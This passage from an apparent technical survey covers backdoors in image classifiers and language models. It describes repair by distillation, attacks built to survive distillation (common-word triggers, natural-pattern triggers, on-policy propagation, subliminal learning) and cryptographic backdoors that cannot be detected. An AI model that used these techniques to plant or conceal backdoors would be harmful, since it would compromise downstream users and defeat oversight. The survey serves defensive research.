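| NAD | 18.69% | 71.48% |
| Unlearning the trigger that DECREE finds | 78.10% | 68.71% |
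| MIMIC | 8.14% | 76.77% |

NAD again removed no more of the backdoor than fine-tuning did. The DECREE result also shows that a pattern good enough to detect a backdoored encoder may be too inaccurate to use for repairing one.

MIMIC appears to preserve accuracy overall only because house-number accuracy rose by about seven points. Accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points on the other four combinations. House-number accuracy also changed after BadEncoder's attack and Mudjacking's repair, so it does not reliably show whether an encoder has kept its original abilities.

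A defender may also apply the method to an encoder that was never backdoored. Han, Sun and colleagues report accuracies of 72.22%, 81.33% and 75.32% in that case, exactly the figures they give for the repaired backdoored encoders. This suggests a copying error, so it is uncertain how much accuracy a clean encoder loses.

### A small clean model as the teacher

The safest teacher is a model that never had the backdoor, but repairing the suspect model may seem pointless if the defender already has a clean one.

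A clean model may be able to repair a suspect model even if it is much weaker. Li and colleagues trained teachers from scratch on 5% of CIFAR10, and these reached accuracies of only 61% to 65%, compared with 85.65% for the suspect model. After the suspect model learned from these teachers with NAD, its attack success rate fell from 100% to below 5%, and its accuracy fell to 75% to 79%, which was still much higher than its teachers'. A fine-tuned teacher preserved more accuracy, at 81.17%.

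The teacher may also be reliable only on clean inputs. NAD's usual teacher still has part of the backdoor and MIMIC's has all of it, so neither teacher is safe to deploy.

For large language models, the clean model may simply be too small for the work. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, use a clean copy of BERT to repair much larger models. They first train all of BERT's weights on clean data for the task. BERT's activations form a shorter list than the large model's, so they add a layer that converts them to the same length. The large model then trains a LoRA adapter to minimise:

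α × classification loss + β × KL divergence between the predictions + γ × squared distance between the final-layer activations

The method is called W2SDefense. The table compares it with training a LoRA adapter on the same task without a teacher, with results averaged over Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen2.5. The news task has four topics.

| Task | Trigger | ASR without teacher | ASR with teacher | Clean accuracy without teacher | Clean accuracy with teacher |
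|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Rare word | 97.5% | 5.2% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Film reviews | Sentence | 91.1% | 10.2% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| Film reviews | Grammatical pattern | 19.8% | 15.7% | 96.1% | 95.8% |
| News | Rare word | 93.4% | 7.7% | 92.8% | 91.9% |
| News | Sentence | 93.9% | 16.6% | 93.2% | 91.3% |
| News | Grammatical pattern | 89.2% | 33.6% | 92.4% | 92.2% |

Training with the teacher removed most of the backdoor for the rare-word and sentence triggers and lowered accuracy by at most two points. It worked less well for the grammatical-pattern trigger. On film reviews, LoRA training without a teacher had already removed most of that backdoor. On news, a third of the attacks still worked after training with the teacher.

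Matching activations did most of the work. In a test with the sentence trigger on film reviews, Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the loss:

| Loss | ASR, Llama 3 | ASR, Vicuna | ASR, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 99.89% | 90.21% | 83.06% |
| Classification and predictions | 84.27% | 91.20% | 68.54% |
| Classification and activations | 5.39% | 5.83% | 32.56% |
| All three | 9.13% | 10.89% | 10.89% |

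A likely reason is that the large model already classified clean reviews correctly, so its predictions were close to BERT's and matching them changed little. Its activations were very different from BERT's, so to match them the adapter had to change how the model represents a review. This could disrupt the backdoor even though no review contained the trigger.

On film reviews, the repaired large models scored only modestly higher (94% to 97%) than a clean BERT tested by Wu and colleagues (91.97%). A company that only needs to classify reviews might reasonably use BERT and discard the suspect model, but one that also needs summaries has more reason to repair it. When Zhao and colleagues applied the method to summary writing, attack success fell from 95.62% to 0.19%. However, each repaired model was trained and tested on only one task, so these results do not show that the backdoor is harmless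 in others.

W2SDefense can require a lot of clean data. The film-review dataset has about 67,000 training examples, and Wu and colleagues used 100,000 reviews from a related dataset when they repeated the method. In their comparison, the average attack success rate after the defence was 27.25% on film reviews and 3.34% on news. The suspect model there was also a BERT, so the clean teacher could have replaced it directly.

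### Moving away from the teacher

A defender who has some triggered inputs can train the student to differ from the backdoored teacher on those inputs, while still teaching it normal behaviour from clean ones.

Wu and colleagues do this with BeDKD, which is for a developer who has the poisoned training set and a few hundred clean examples. The main tests used 320 clean examples per class. The method has three steps:

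1. Copy the suspect model and train the copy on clean examples with deliberately wrong labels. An additional loss keeps its other behaviour close to the suspect model's. The copy then misclassifies clean inputs but should still respond to the trigger.
2. Run both models on the poisoned training set. If their predictions for an example are almost the same, it probably contains the trigger. Collect 32 such examples.
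3. Train a second copy of the suspect model, alternating between two kinds of distillation. On clean examples, it learns the correct labels and matches the suspect model. On the 32 flagged examples, the loss has the opposite sign, so training moves it away from both the attacker's label and the suspect model.

The first copy does not have to recognise every poisoned example, because the method needs only 32. In tests on film reviews, it missed about half of the poisoned examples whose trigger was a poetic style, but wrongly flagged only about 1% of clean examples on average.

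On BERT, BeDKD lowered the average attack success rate from 95.95% to 1.79% for film reviews and from 99.19% to 0.81% for news. Clean accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point in both cases. More clean data did not always help. The success rate of the poetic-style attack rose from 1.94% with 80 clean examples per class to 10.09% with 640, probably because the 32 flagged examples then had less influence.

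Someone who downloads a finished model has no poisoned training set, but may receive triggered inputs while using it. *DUP*, a method from Hu, Ding and colleagues, monitors a language model's activations for such inputs. It measures how far they are from those of clean text, and whether the changes from layer to layer are dominated by a single direction. The defender sets the threshold so that about 5% of clean inputs exceed it. The flagged inputs then become training data for a copy of the suspect model with a LoRA adapter, which minimises:

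λ1 × classification loss on clean inputs − λ2 × KL divergence from the suspect model on flagged inputs

Hu, Ding and colleagues tested DUP on film reviews with four models and four kinds of trigger. After the repair, attack success was at most 5.81%. The repair worked even when the detector was not very accurate. With a grammatical trigger on BERT, the detector missed 44% of triggered inputs, but the repair still reduced attack success to 5.48%.

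Clean accuracy after DUP ranged from 83.5% to 92.0%. On Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters and a rare-word trigger, DUP left a clean accuracy of 91.21% and an attack success rate of 0.22%. Zhao and colleagues repaired the same model against a similar trigger and reported a clean accuracy of 96.38% and an attack success rate of 6.38%. The set-ups differ, but the comparison suggests that DUP removes more of the backdoor and loses more accuracy. Without the classification loss, DUP removed the backdoor completely but made the model useless.

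Pushing a student away from the teacher's wrong answer also does not guarantee that it learns the right one. In an invented example, a backdoored news classifier receives a business story containing the trigger and assigns probabilities of 0.97 to "sports", 0.015 to "world", 0.01 to "business" and 0.005 to "science". A student that assigns a probability of 1 to "business" has a KL divergence of 4.6 from this teacher, compared with 5.3 for one that assigns it to "science". DUP's second term therefore favours "science", the answer to which the teacher assigns the lowest probability.

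Film reviews avoid this problem because they have only two classes, so any answer other than the attacker's is correct. With four news topics, an answer other than the attacker's can still be wrong, and BeDKD does not report accuracy on triggered news stories. UNMASK is safer in this respect because it trains the student towards the answer the model gives without the trigger.

### Working without trusted data

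All these methods need data the defender knows is clean. They also train the model through all its layers, even when they update only a small adapter. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) consider a user who downloads an encoder, collects labelled pictures from sources that may also be poisoned, and has only enough computing power to train the last few layers.

Poisoned pictures are harder to find when only a classifier is trained on top of a fixed encoder. The encoder does not adapt to the poisoned data, so the embeddings of poisoned and clean pictures stay mixed. Zhang and colleagues tested this setup by adding a patch trigger to a fifth of the pictures in one class of a CIFAR10 training set. Spectral Signatures flagged 49.8% of the poisoned pictures but also 37.2% of the clean ones, while STRIP flagged 6.1% of the poisoned pictures. Reversed distillation would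 be risky with such unreliable labels, since it would train the student away from correct answers on many clean pictures.

Their alternative, T-Core, looks for pictures and parts of the encoder that it can trust, instead of trying to find everything that is poisoned:

1. Choose a few pictures from each class whose relations to other pictures stay stable from layer to layer.
2. Train a model to forget these pictures while learning the rest. Other clean pictures of the same kind should become harder to classify, so add those with the highest loss to the trusted set.
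3. Use the trusted set to test the encoder's channels, by making the network unlearn and then recover its ability to classify, and keep the channels that appear clean.
4. Train the classifier with the trusted pictures and channels, and gradually add more pictures.

T-Core keeps the parts of the suspect encoder that pass its test, along with what they learned in pretraining, so unlike MIMIC it does not have to teach a blank encoder everything from a small set of images. Zhang and colleagues tested it against five attacks on encoders and seven on datasets, and report that none of 14 existing defences matched it. T-Core depends on the first few images being clean, because every later step builds on them.

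## Backdoors that pass through distillation

Distillation removes a backdoor only if nothing in the clean data activates the trigger, even partly.

With ordinary triggers, this assumption holds well. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) took six Llama 2 models with triggers that made them answer harmful requests, and distilled each into a clean Llama 2 using Alpaca, a public set of instructions. With the trigger present, the teachers gave harmful answers to between 10% and 93% of requests, and the students to at most 5.7%. Five of the teachers had weak backdoors, with attack success rates below 37%, so only the sixth was a demanding test. Its success rate was 93.3%, and its student's was 2.0%.

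*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the same with four older attacks on image classifiers. The attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time on the teachers and less than 1% on the students.

Both papers also describe backdoors that break the assumption. In the two-weight example, this means that b is sometimes 1 in the clean data, so the student learns w2 = 5 from the teacher. The student can learn this even if the clean data never contains the whole trigger. Suppose the trigger has three parts, and b is 1/3 when one part is present. The teacher then outputs a + 5/3, and a student that matches this on enough inputs ends with weights (1, 5).

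A student that starts from clean weights and is trained only on clean inputs can learn a backdoor only from the teacher's outputs on those inputs. If the backdoor transfers, those outputs must differ somewhere from a clean model's, and a defender can look for that difference.

### Triggers made of common words

De Muri and colleagues' attack, T-MTB, uses as its trigger a set of words that are each common in the user's data but seldom occur together. In one test the words were "following", "given" and "sentence", which each appear in thousands of Alpaca's instructions but appear together in only 128. One word alone slightly raises the probability of the attacker's output, usually too little to change what the teacher writes, but a student trained on the teacher's probabilities still learns this increase.

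The attacker has to guess what data the user will choose, which is feasible because many developers use the same public datasets. The table shows what happened when the attacker expected Alpaca and the user distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a 3-billion-parameter one. One backdoor made the model answer harmful requests, and the other made it reply in French. The last column gives the rate of harmful answers from a student distilled from a clean teacher.

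| Student's training data | ASR, harmful answers | ASR, French | Harmful answers, clean teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 23.9% | 62.8% | 10% |
| Programming tasks | 8.9% | 50.2% | 9% |
| Real conversations (ShareGPT) | 7.8% | 13.4% | 9% |
| Mathematics | 24.0% | 10.6% | 20% |

The French backdoor clearly passed to the students, even on data the attacker had not expected. The evidence that the harmful-request backdoor passed to them is weaker. On programming tasks and conversations, the trigger made the student answer more harmful requests than it did without the trigger, but no more than a student with a clean teacher. An attacker who prepared for several datasets did better, reaching 59.9% on the conversations.

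To test their explanation, De Muri and colleagues removed every Alpaca example that contained any of the trigger words, then gradually put them back. The more of these examples the student trained on, the more of the backdoor it learned. Most of the effect came from examples with only one of the words.

A student from another model family was also vulnerable. With Llama 2 as the teacher and Mistral as the student, the French backdoor fired on 68.6% of triggered prompts and 3.3% of clean ones. The student answered about 21% of harmful requests with or without the trigger, so the harmful-request backdoor no longer depended on it.

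Reading the teacher's answers would have exposed the French backdoor. The teacher in the table replied in French to 4.4% of prompts without the trigger, so a sample of 100 answers would almost certainly have included at least one French reply. The other teacher's answers contained no such sign, since without the trigger it refused more harmful requests than the original model did. But its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, had fallen from 0.55 to 0.46, so a developer who compared it with the original release would have had a reason to investigate. They could then have compared the two models' token probabilities on the distillation prompts and looked for words that coincided with a shift in those probabilities.

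### Patterns that ordinary photographs already contain

In Lee and colleagues' image attack, Discover-and-Relabel (DAR), the attacker looks for a pattern that a few per cent of ordinary photographs already share, then trains the teacher to give those photographs the target label. The attacker does not alter the training photographs. One version uses the contents of a small corner patch as the pattern, and the other uses the broad variations in brightness and colour across the picture. To attack a model later, the attacker edits a picture so that it has the pattern.

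In the two-weight example, b is now 1 for about 5% of clean inputs with the corner version and 3% with the other. The student trains on many examples of the teacher applying the attacker's rule. The table shows attack success rates on ImageNet for two pairs of classifiers, with a simple patch trigger for comparison.

| Attack | ResNet50 teacher | ResNet18 student | ResNet18 teacher | Half-width ResNet18 student |
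|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple patch | 99.11% | 0.11% | 99% | 0.12% |
| DAR, corner patch | 99.95% | 96.23% | 99.93% | 94.83% |
| DAR, brightness and colour | 100% | 96.65% | 100% | 98.96% |

The paper's abstract says that attack success stays above 96%, which is true of three of the four students.

Changing the student's architecture helped only a little. When a ResNet50 taught a small transformer, the two versions still succeeded 88.42% and 96.19% of the time. Switching to photographs from COCO, another public collection, did not help, and both versions succeeded 100% of the time.

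The attack failed completely when the student trained on 50 ImageNet classes that did not include the target class. Lee and colleagues conclude that the backdoor passes on only if the student's data contains the pattern. But they also found that the corner pattern was spread fairly evenly across classes, so many of the remaining photographs should still have contained it. The attack may instead have failed because training did too little to make the student predict a class absent from its data. A defender would also need to know the target class to use this result.

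Counting the teacher's predictions would probably expose a weakness in DAR. The ResNet50 teacher's clean accuracy fell from 76.74% to 73.12% with the corner version and to 74.62% with the other. If the teacher put every photograph with the pattern into the target class, accuracy should fall by about 5% and 3% of its original value, or 3.8 and 2.3 points. The actual losses were 3.6 and 2.1 points. The teacher therefore seems to assign the target label to several per cent of clean photographs, when each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes should get about 0.1%. Anyone could check this without labels by running a varied set of photographs through the teacher and counting the predictions for each class.

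Standard defences were less reliable. Clean fine-tuning left the brightness-and-colour version working 99.8% of the time on the ResNet50 teacher. A pruning method called CLP removed the corner version completely but left the brightness-and-colour version working at least 97% of the time.

The idea of using natural features is older than DAR. *INK* (2023) describes an image backdoor of this kind that worked about as well on students as on their teacher.

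An attacker can also plant a backdoor through the distillation data. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes an attack that poisons the images and leaves the teacher clean. The attacker alters some images so that the teacher mistakes them for the target class, and adds a trigger to them. The student learns to associate the trigger with the target class, although the teacher does not. The attack worked with 10% of the images poisoned. No scan of the teacher could find the problem, so the developer would have to check where the images came from.

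### Attacks that anticipate the student

An attacker can train the teacher so that its backdoor survives distillation, instead of relying on common patterns. *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* (2021) introduced this approach for image classifiers. The attacker simulates the user's distillation with a stand-in student, and optimises the trigger and teacher so that the backdoor transfers to that student.

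In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) repeated the attack and found that much of its apparent success had another cause. They first tested its trigger on clean models.

| Dataset | ASR, clean teacher | ASR, attacked teacher | Accuracy, clean teacher | Accuracy, attacked teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 94.41% | 97.64% | 90.63% | 73.75% |
| 50 ImageNet classes | 1.18% | 90.09% | 74.09% | 27.34% |

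On CIFAR10, the trigger also fooled models that had no backdoor. It was a universal adversarial perturbation, like the natural triggers that AMDET found in CLIP, so its success on students is little evidence that distillation passed on a backdoor. On ImageNet the backdoor was real, and between 54% and 62% of attacks worked on students trained to match the teacher's predictions. But the teacher had lost nearly two-thirds of its accuracy, so most developers would have rejected it after an ordinary accuracy test.

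That test would not catch Wang and Zhao's own attack, BackWeak, which does not use a stand-in student. Its trigger is faint and has almost no effect on clean models. The attack ties the backdoor to features the teacher also uses for clean images, so the teacher's outputs on those images carry some of the backdoor signal. On the ImageNet classes, the teacher's accuracy fell by only 2.4 points, and 70% to 81% of attacks worked on students trained to match its predictions. A developer would have to look for a trigger in the finished student, for example with Neural Cleanse, though that search may miss a faint pattern spread across the whole image.

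Scanning the student is also the obvious precaution against a later attack. In 2025, *Taught Well Learned Ill* described a backdoor that is dormant in the teacher and becomes active in the student after distillation on clean data, so a scan of the teacher could miss it. Wang and Zhao suspect that this trigger is also a universal perturbation, and that the attacker trains the teacher to resist it but the student does not inherit the resistance. They note that the attack failed when its inventors replaced the optimised trigger with a plain patch.

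### When the student writes and the teacher scores

In most distillation of language models, the student learns from fixed answers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer to each prompt. At every token, the teacher supplies its probabilities for what should come next, and training reduces:

average over tokens of KL(student's probabilities ‖ teacher's probabilities)

The student therefore gets feedback on the text it actually produces, including its mistakes.

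In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (November 2026) tested whether this method passes on backdoors. They trained teachers to answer harmful requests when the prompt contained an uncommon but natural word, such as "atlas" in place of "map". They then trained students on about 10,000 prompts without prepared answers. In the main test, 2% of the prompts (about 200) contained the trigger.

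The table compares on-policy distillation with three methods that use fixed answers. Teacher and student were both Llama models with 3 billion parameters.

| Method | ASR | False-trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 89.2% | 15.8% |
| Fixed answers, text only | 56.7% | 6.7% |
| Fixed answers, teacher's probabilities | 61.7% | 8.3% |
| Fixed answers, same loss as on-policy | 53.3% | 16.7% |

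The last row differs from the first mainly in who wrote the text, so the student seems to become more vulnerable when it learns from its own answers. The false-trigger rates for these two methods varied by more than 12 points between runs, so they are very uncertain. When only 0.5% of prompts contained the trigger, attack success still ranged from 31.7% to 71.7% across four pairs of models.

The student evidently learned the backdoor from small changes in the teacher's probabilities, even on harmless text. Fu and colleagues first tested whether the student learned it by occasionally writing something harmful by chance and being rewarded by the teacher. They discarded all harmful answers before the teacher scored them, and the student still acquired the backdoor. They then gave the teacher matching prompts with and without the trigger, and replaced its two sets of probabilities with their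 average. The difference between the student's triggered and clean behaviour almost disappeared.

The attacker must get prompts containing the trigger into the training set, perhaps by publishing prompts along with the teacher. Fu and colleagues consider such sparse triggers difficult to spot by inspection, but a word count might reveal a trigger that is one fixed word, as in their examples. "Atlas" is rare in ordinary text, so it would stand out if it appeared in 200 of 10,000 prompts. A developer who wrote their own prompts would probably use the trigger word too seldom for the attack to work.

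### Difference Gated Distillation

Fu and colleagues also propose a defence, Difference Gated Distillation. It replaces uncommon words in each prompt with synonyms, then asks the teacher for its probabilities with the original prompt, q, and with the rewritten one, q_R. For each token it calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

s = ½ KL(q ‖ m) + ½ KL(q_R ‖ m), where m = (q + q_R) / 2

If s is above a threshold, the student learns from q_R instead of q. Suppose the choice is between "Sure" and "Sorry". If the original word raises the probability of "Sure" from 2% to 10%, s is about 0.015. An increase from 2% to only 3% gives an s of about 0.0005. At the recommended threshold of 0.0025, the defence replaces the teacher's probabilities in the first case and keeps them in the second.

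With this threshold, attack success fell from 89.2% to 15.0% and the false-trigger rate from 15.8% to 5.0%. ONION, the filter that removes odd words, left them at 30.8% and 21.7%. A lower threshold removes more of the backdoor but also more of what the teacher has to offer, as scores for following instructions and general knowledge show:

| Threshold | ASR | False-trigger rate | Instructions | Knowledge |
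|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 4.2% | 55.7% | 53.2% |
| 0.0025 | 15.0% | 5.0% | 71.3% | 59.8% |
| 0.005 | 24.2% | 8.3% | 73.1% | 61.7% |
| 0.01 | 31.7% | 5.8% | 75.0% | 62.8% |
| 0.02 | 40.0% | 9.2% | 78.1% | 64.3% |

Compared with the loosest setting, the recommended one lowers the instruction score by about seven points and the knowledge score by about four. It also leaves a backdoor that works about one time in seven, which is enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. Because the defence ignores common words, it would probably miss a T-MTB trigger such as "following", "given" and "sentence".

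### Subliminal learning

A backdoor may also reach a student through data unrelated to the trigger or the behaviour. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a teacher model could pass a preference for owls to a student through sequences of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. The preference transferred when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when a GPT-4.1 teacher was used to train a Qwen student.

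A variant of the two-weight example shows how this could happen. Suppose the base model's output is

f(a, b) = a + θ·(0.01 + 5·b)

with θ = 0, and the attacker plants a backdoor by changing θ to 1. Triggered outputs rise by 5.01 and clean outputs by only 0.01. A student that starts from the base model and matches the teacher's clean outputs will slowly move θ to 1 as well, and so acquire the backdoor. In a different base model, separate weights might control the two effects. A student built on that one would learn the shift of 0.01 and nothing else.

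Experiments now show that backdoors can move this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. The model then generated number sequences containing no names and no French. Students built on the same base model learned to match the backdoored model's probabilities on about 90,000 of these sequences.

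| Prompt | Teacher answers in French | Student answers in French |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's name from the teacher's training | 95.5% | 23.5% |
| Other woman's name | 95.1% | 20.2% |
| Man's name or no name | 0% | 0% |

Results for the three students ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%. A student that learned only from the numbers, without the teacher's probabilities, needed 4.5 million sequences, and its rate peaked at 17.0% before ending at 8.5%. Dubiński and colleagues present this as proof that such transfer is possible and do not estimate how common it is in practice.

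Filtering the training data would not have helped, since it contained nothing suspicious. Testing the student on ordinary questions would have exposed this backdoor, because women's names are common, but it would not have exposed one with a rare trigger. A defender could also examine how training changed the student's weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) uses a student's LoRA adapter and the base model to identify traits the student has picked up, without needing the training data. That method looks for traits such as a favourite animal, and a behaviour that depends on a trigger may be harder to find.

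### Choosing the student's starting weights

These results suggest building the student on a different base model from the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that subliminal learning requires shared starting weights, because the student must already have the structures that connect the teacher's trait to its numbers. Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer between base models, but tested this with a letter-counting skill, not the backdoor.

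Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that shared weights help a preference pass from teacher to student but are not essential. They gave small teacher models a favourite animal and trained students on number sequences the teachers generated. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended with a stronger preference than any student in the control group. When the two differed in starting weights and in the order of their pretraining data, 19% did. Among the students that beat every control, the median rise in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points for identical models and 0.8 points for different ones.

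On-policy distillation largely removed this protection. Tang and colleagues found that preferences did not transfer consistently better when the teacher and student shared a base model. In 13 of 30 pairs, a teacher from a different model passed on more of the preference than one built on the student's own base. They tested preferences rather than backdoors, mostly in models far smaller than those people deploy.

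Using a different base model for the student is therefore a sensible precaution against subliminal learning from fixed data, but it does not protect against triggers that the clean data already contains. T-MTB passed from Llama to Mistral, and DAR passed from a convolutional network to a transformer. A different base model can also make distillation harder, because matching token probabilities is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens. This gives developers a reason to choose a student from the teacher's own family.

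## Proven and practical limits of testing and repair

Most of the failures described so far involve one defence and one attack, so a better defence might have succeeded. But cryptographers have constructed backdoors that no efficient test can find, provided certain mathematical problems are as hard as most experts believe.

### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly sells applicants instructions for changing a few unimportant digits in their application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves the loan.

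They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the company's model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. An efficient algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so it can't try every possible key. They prove separate results for a bank that can only query the model and for one that has its weights.

**Query access.** This result applies to any model and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can compute a valid signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The company builds a signature checker into the model. The checker treats most of the application as the message and the unimportant digits as a possible signature, and it overrides the model's normal answer when the signature is valid.

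The bank would have to forge a signature to find an application that activates the backdoor. Trigger inversion would fail for the same reason, even if the bank had the weights. But someone who examines the weights might notice the signature checker, because this construction does not hide it.

Each application needs a different signature, so examples of triggered applications do not help anyone make another triggered application. The need for a different signature each time would also defeat a repair like Mudjacking, which copies the trigger from one failed input to others.

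Fine-tuning may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network can be converted into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but does not change under gradient descent. But a developer would probably suspect a model that learned nothing from further training.

**Weight access.** Here the bank can examine the weights and the training data, but the result covers only two simple kinds of network. Both have a single hidden layer with random weights. In one kind, the model's answer is:

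sign of [sum over i of w_i × cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i))]

Training sets only the weights w_i, while g_i and b_i stay random. The company draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding a secret list of numbers to the input x then shifts each cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign and therefore the model's answer. Telling the patterned numbers apart from truly random ones is as hard as solving the lattice problems behind much post-quantum cryptography.

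The company tampers only with the random numbers and otherwise runs the agreed algorithm on the bank's own data. The bank could therefore demand a mathematical proof that the company ran the algorithm and still receive a backdoored model, unless the bank also controlled or checked the random numbers. This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature one, because anyone who sees the original and altered versions of an application can subtract one from the other to get the trigger.

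Most modern networks start from random weights and then train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the starting weights would survive that training.

### Sparse secrets in pretrained classifiers

In May 2026, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the weight-access result to pretrained image classifiers with many layers. Their attack changes some columns of weights in the final, fully connected layers:

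backdoored column = original column + random noise + ξ·s

Here ξ is a random number and s is a secret direction with only a few non-zero entries, which carries the trigger's signal. The proof compares the backdoored model with a clean reference that has the noise but not the signal:

reference column = original column + random noise

To tell them apart, a defender must decide whether the columns vary slightly more along one unknown direction with few non-zero entries. This is the sparse PCA problem. Spectral Signatures looks for the direction of greatest variation, but here the noise hides the signal. Trying every set of positions for the non-zero entries would take too long. In a layer with 512 inputs, the rule used in the experiments gives s 22 non-zero entries, and there are about 2 × 10^38 ways to choose their positions.

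"Undetectable" here means that no efficient algorithm can reliably distinguish the backdoored model from a noisy clean copy, even when given the original weights. A defender who has the original weights can still see that someone has changed them. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector must accept the noisy copy, because it behaves like the original. But a company choosing a model to download can reject any copy with unexplained changes.

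The theorem applies in the limit of very wide layers and gives no numerical guarantee for a layer of a particular size. It also assumes that sparse PCA is hard, which is widely believed but unproven.

The experiments covered three architectures and three datasets, with ten runs of each combination.

| Dataset | Architecture | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
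| CIFAR10 | Small convolutional network | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR10 | ResNet18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR10 | Vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| House numbers | Small convolutional network | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| House numbers | ResNet18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| House numbers | Vision transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Traffic signs | Small convolutional network | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
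| Traffic signs | ResNet18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| Traffic signs | Vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors did little better than guessing. Their flagging rates for backdoored and reference models differed by only 12 percentage points on average.

A plain accuracy test might have done better. Adding noise alone changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, whereas the backdoor lowered the convolutional networks' accuracy by 6 to 9 points on average. A defender with the original model and some labelled pictures could often have told a backdoored network from one with only added noise. This does not contradict a theorem about very wide layers, but it means the attack was well hidden in practice only in the vision transformers.

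The trigger also worked on some clean models. It succeeded 28.6% of the time on the clean convolutional network for house numbers, so the backdoor did not account for all of the 75.5% in the table. Fine-tuning on 1% of the training data cut attack success on ResNet18 for traffic signs to 21.9%, but left it at 99% or more for two of the three architectures on CIFAR10.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

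*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) responds to the earlier impossibility results by showing that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

Suppose the correct answer is always 3x, but a backdoored model answers 100 when x is 7. The defender can split 7 into two random parts, such as 2.4 and 4.6, and ask the model about each. The model answers 7.2 and 13.8, which add up to the correct answer of 21. The attacker does not know which parts the defender will choose, and cannot corrupt many inputs without lowering the model's accuracy. Repeating this with other random parts makes the result more reliable.

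The method needs only query access and assumes nothing about the suspect model that the defender cannot check. Its conditions concern the correct answers instead:

- If these are close to a linear or polynomial function, the defender can compute a safe answer for one input at a time.
- If they are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, the defender can produce an entire clean model. This class includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of the inputs.

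The correct label for a photograph is unlikely to be a simple function of its pixels, so these results do not yet provide a defence for CLIP or a language model. The random parts must also resemble ordinary inputs. In the two-weight example, b is 0 in every clean input and no combination of clean inputs gives b = 1, so the defender could not use this method to correct a triggered input.

An earlier proposal, from the 2022 paper, was to add random noise to each input and average the model's answers. This can neutralise a trigger that changes the input by much less than the noise does. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger change or corrupt the answers for all nearby inputs.

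### When a defender can recognise a trigger

A defender may also try to recognise a triggered input when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean model from some class of models.
2. One input, drawn at random from the distribution, becomes the trigger.
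3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger, but can differ from the clean model on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and must decide which.

The random trigger is essential. Suppose each model in the class outputs 1 for exactly one input and 0 for all others. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose a clean model that outputs 1 only for the trigger, then make the "backdoored" model by moving the 1 to a random input. The defender could not tell the two cases apart, because in both they would see a model that outputs 1 for one random input and another random input for which it outputs 0.

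With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is about:

1 − constant × VC dimension × ε

The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes the label of one input in ten million, the defender's chance of failure is around one in 10,000. If the backdoor changes the label of one input in 1,000, the defender may do no better than guessing.

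The winning strategy resembles distillation into several untrained student models. The defender trains several predictors, each on a small sample of the suspect model's answers, and uses them to predict the answer for the input in question. If most of the predictions differ from the suspect model's answer, the defender rejects the input. Each sample has to be small enough that it probably contains none of the inputs the attacker changed.

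Real defenders have limited computing power, so they need efficient defences. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of models that an algorithm can learn efficiently, and for some classes that no algorithm can. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all programs of polynomial size. Since large neural networks can represent such programs, an efficient defence that works for every network probably does not exist.

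The attacker in this game has less freedom than a real one, who can choose a trigger that appears in no ordinary photograph, such as a white square. The positive results therefore do not apply directly to most of the attacks in the earlier sections. The negative result is stronger because the defender can lose even against this restricted attacker.

### Why poisoned data cannot hide a cryptographic trigger

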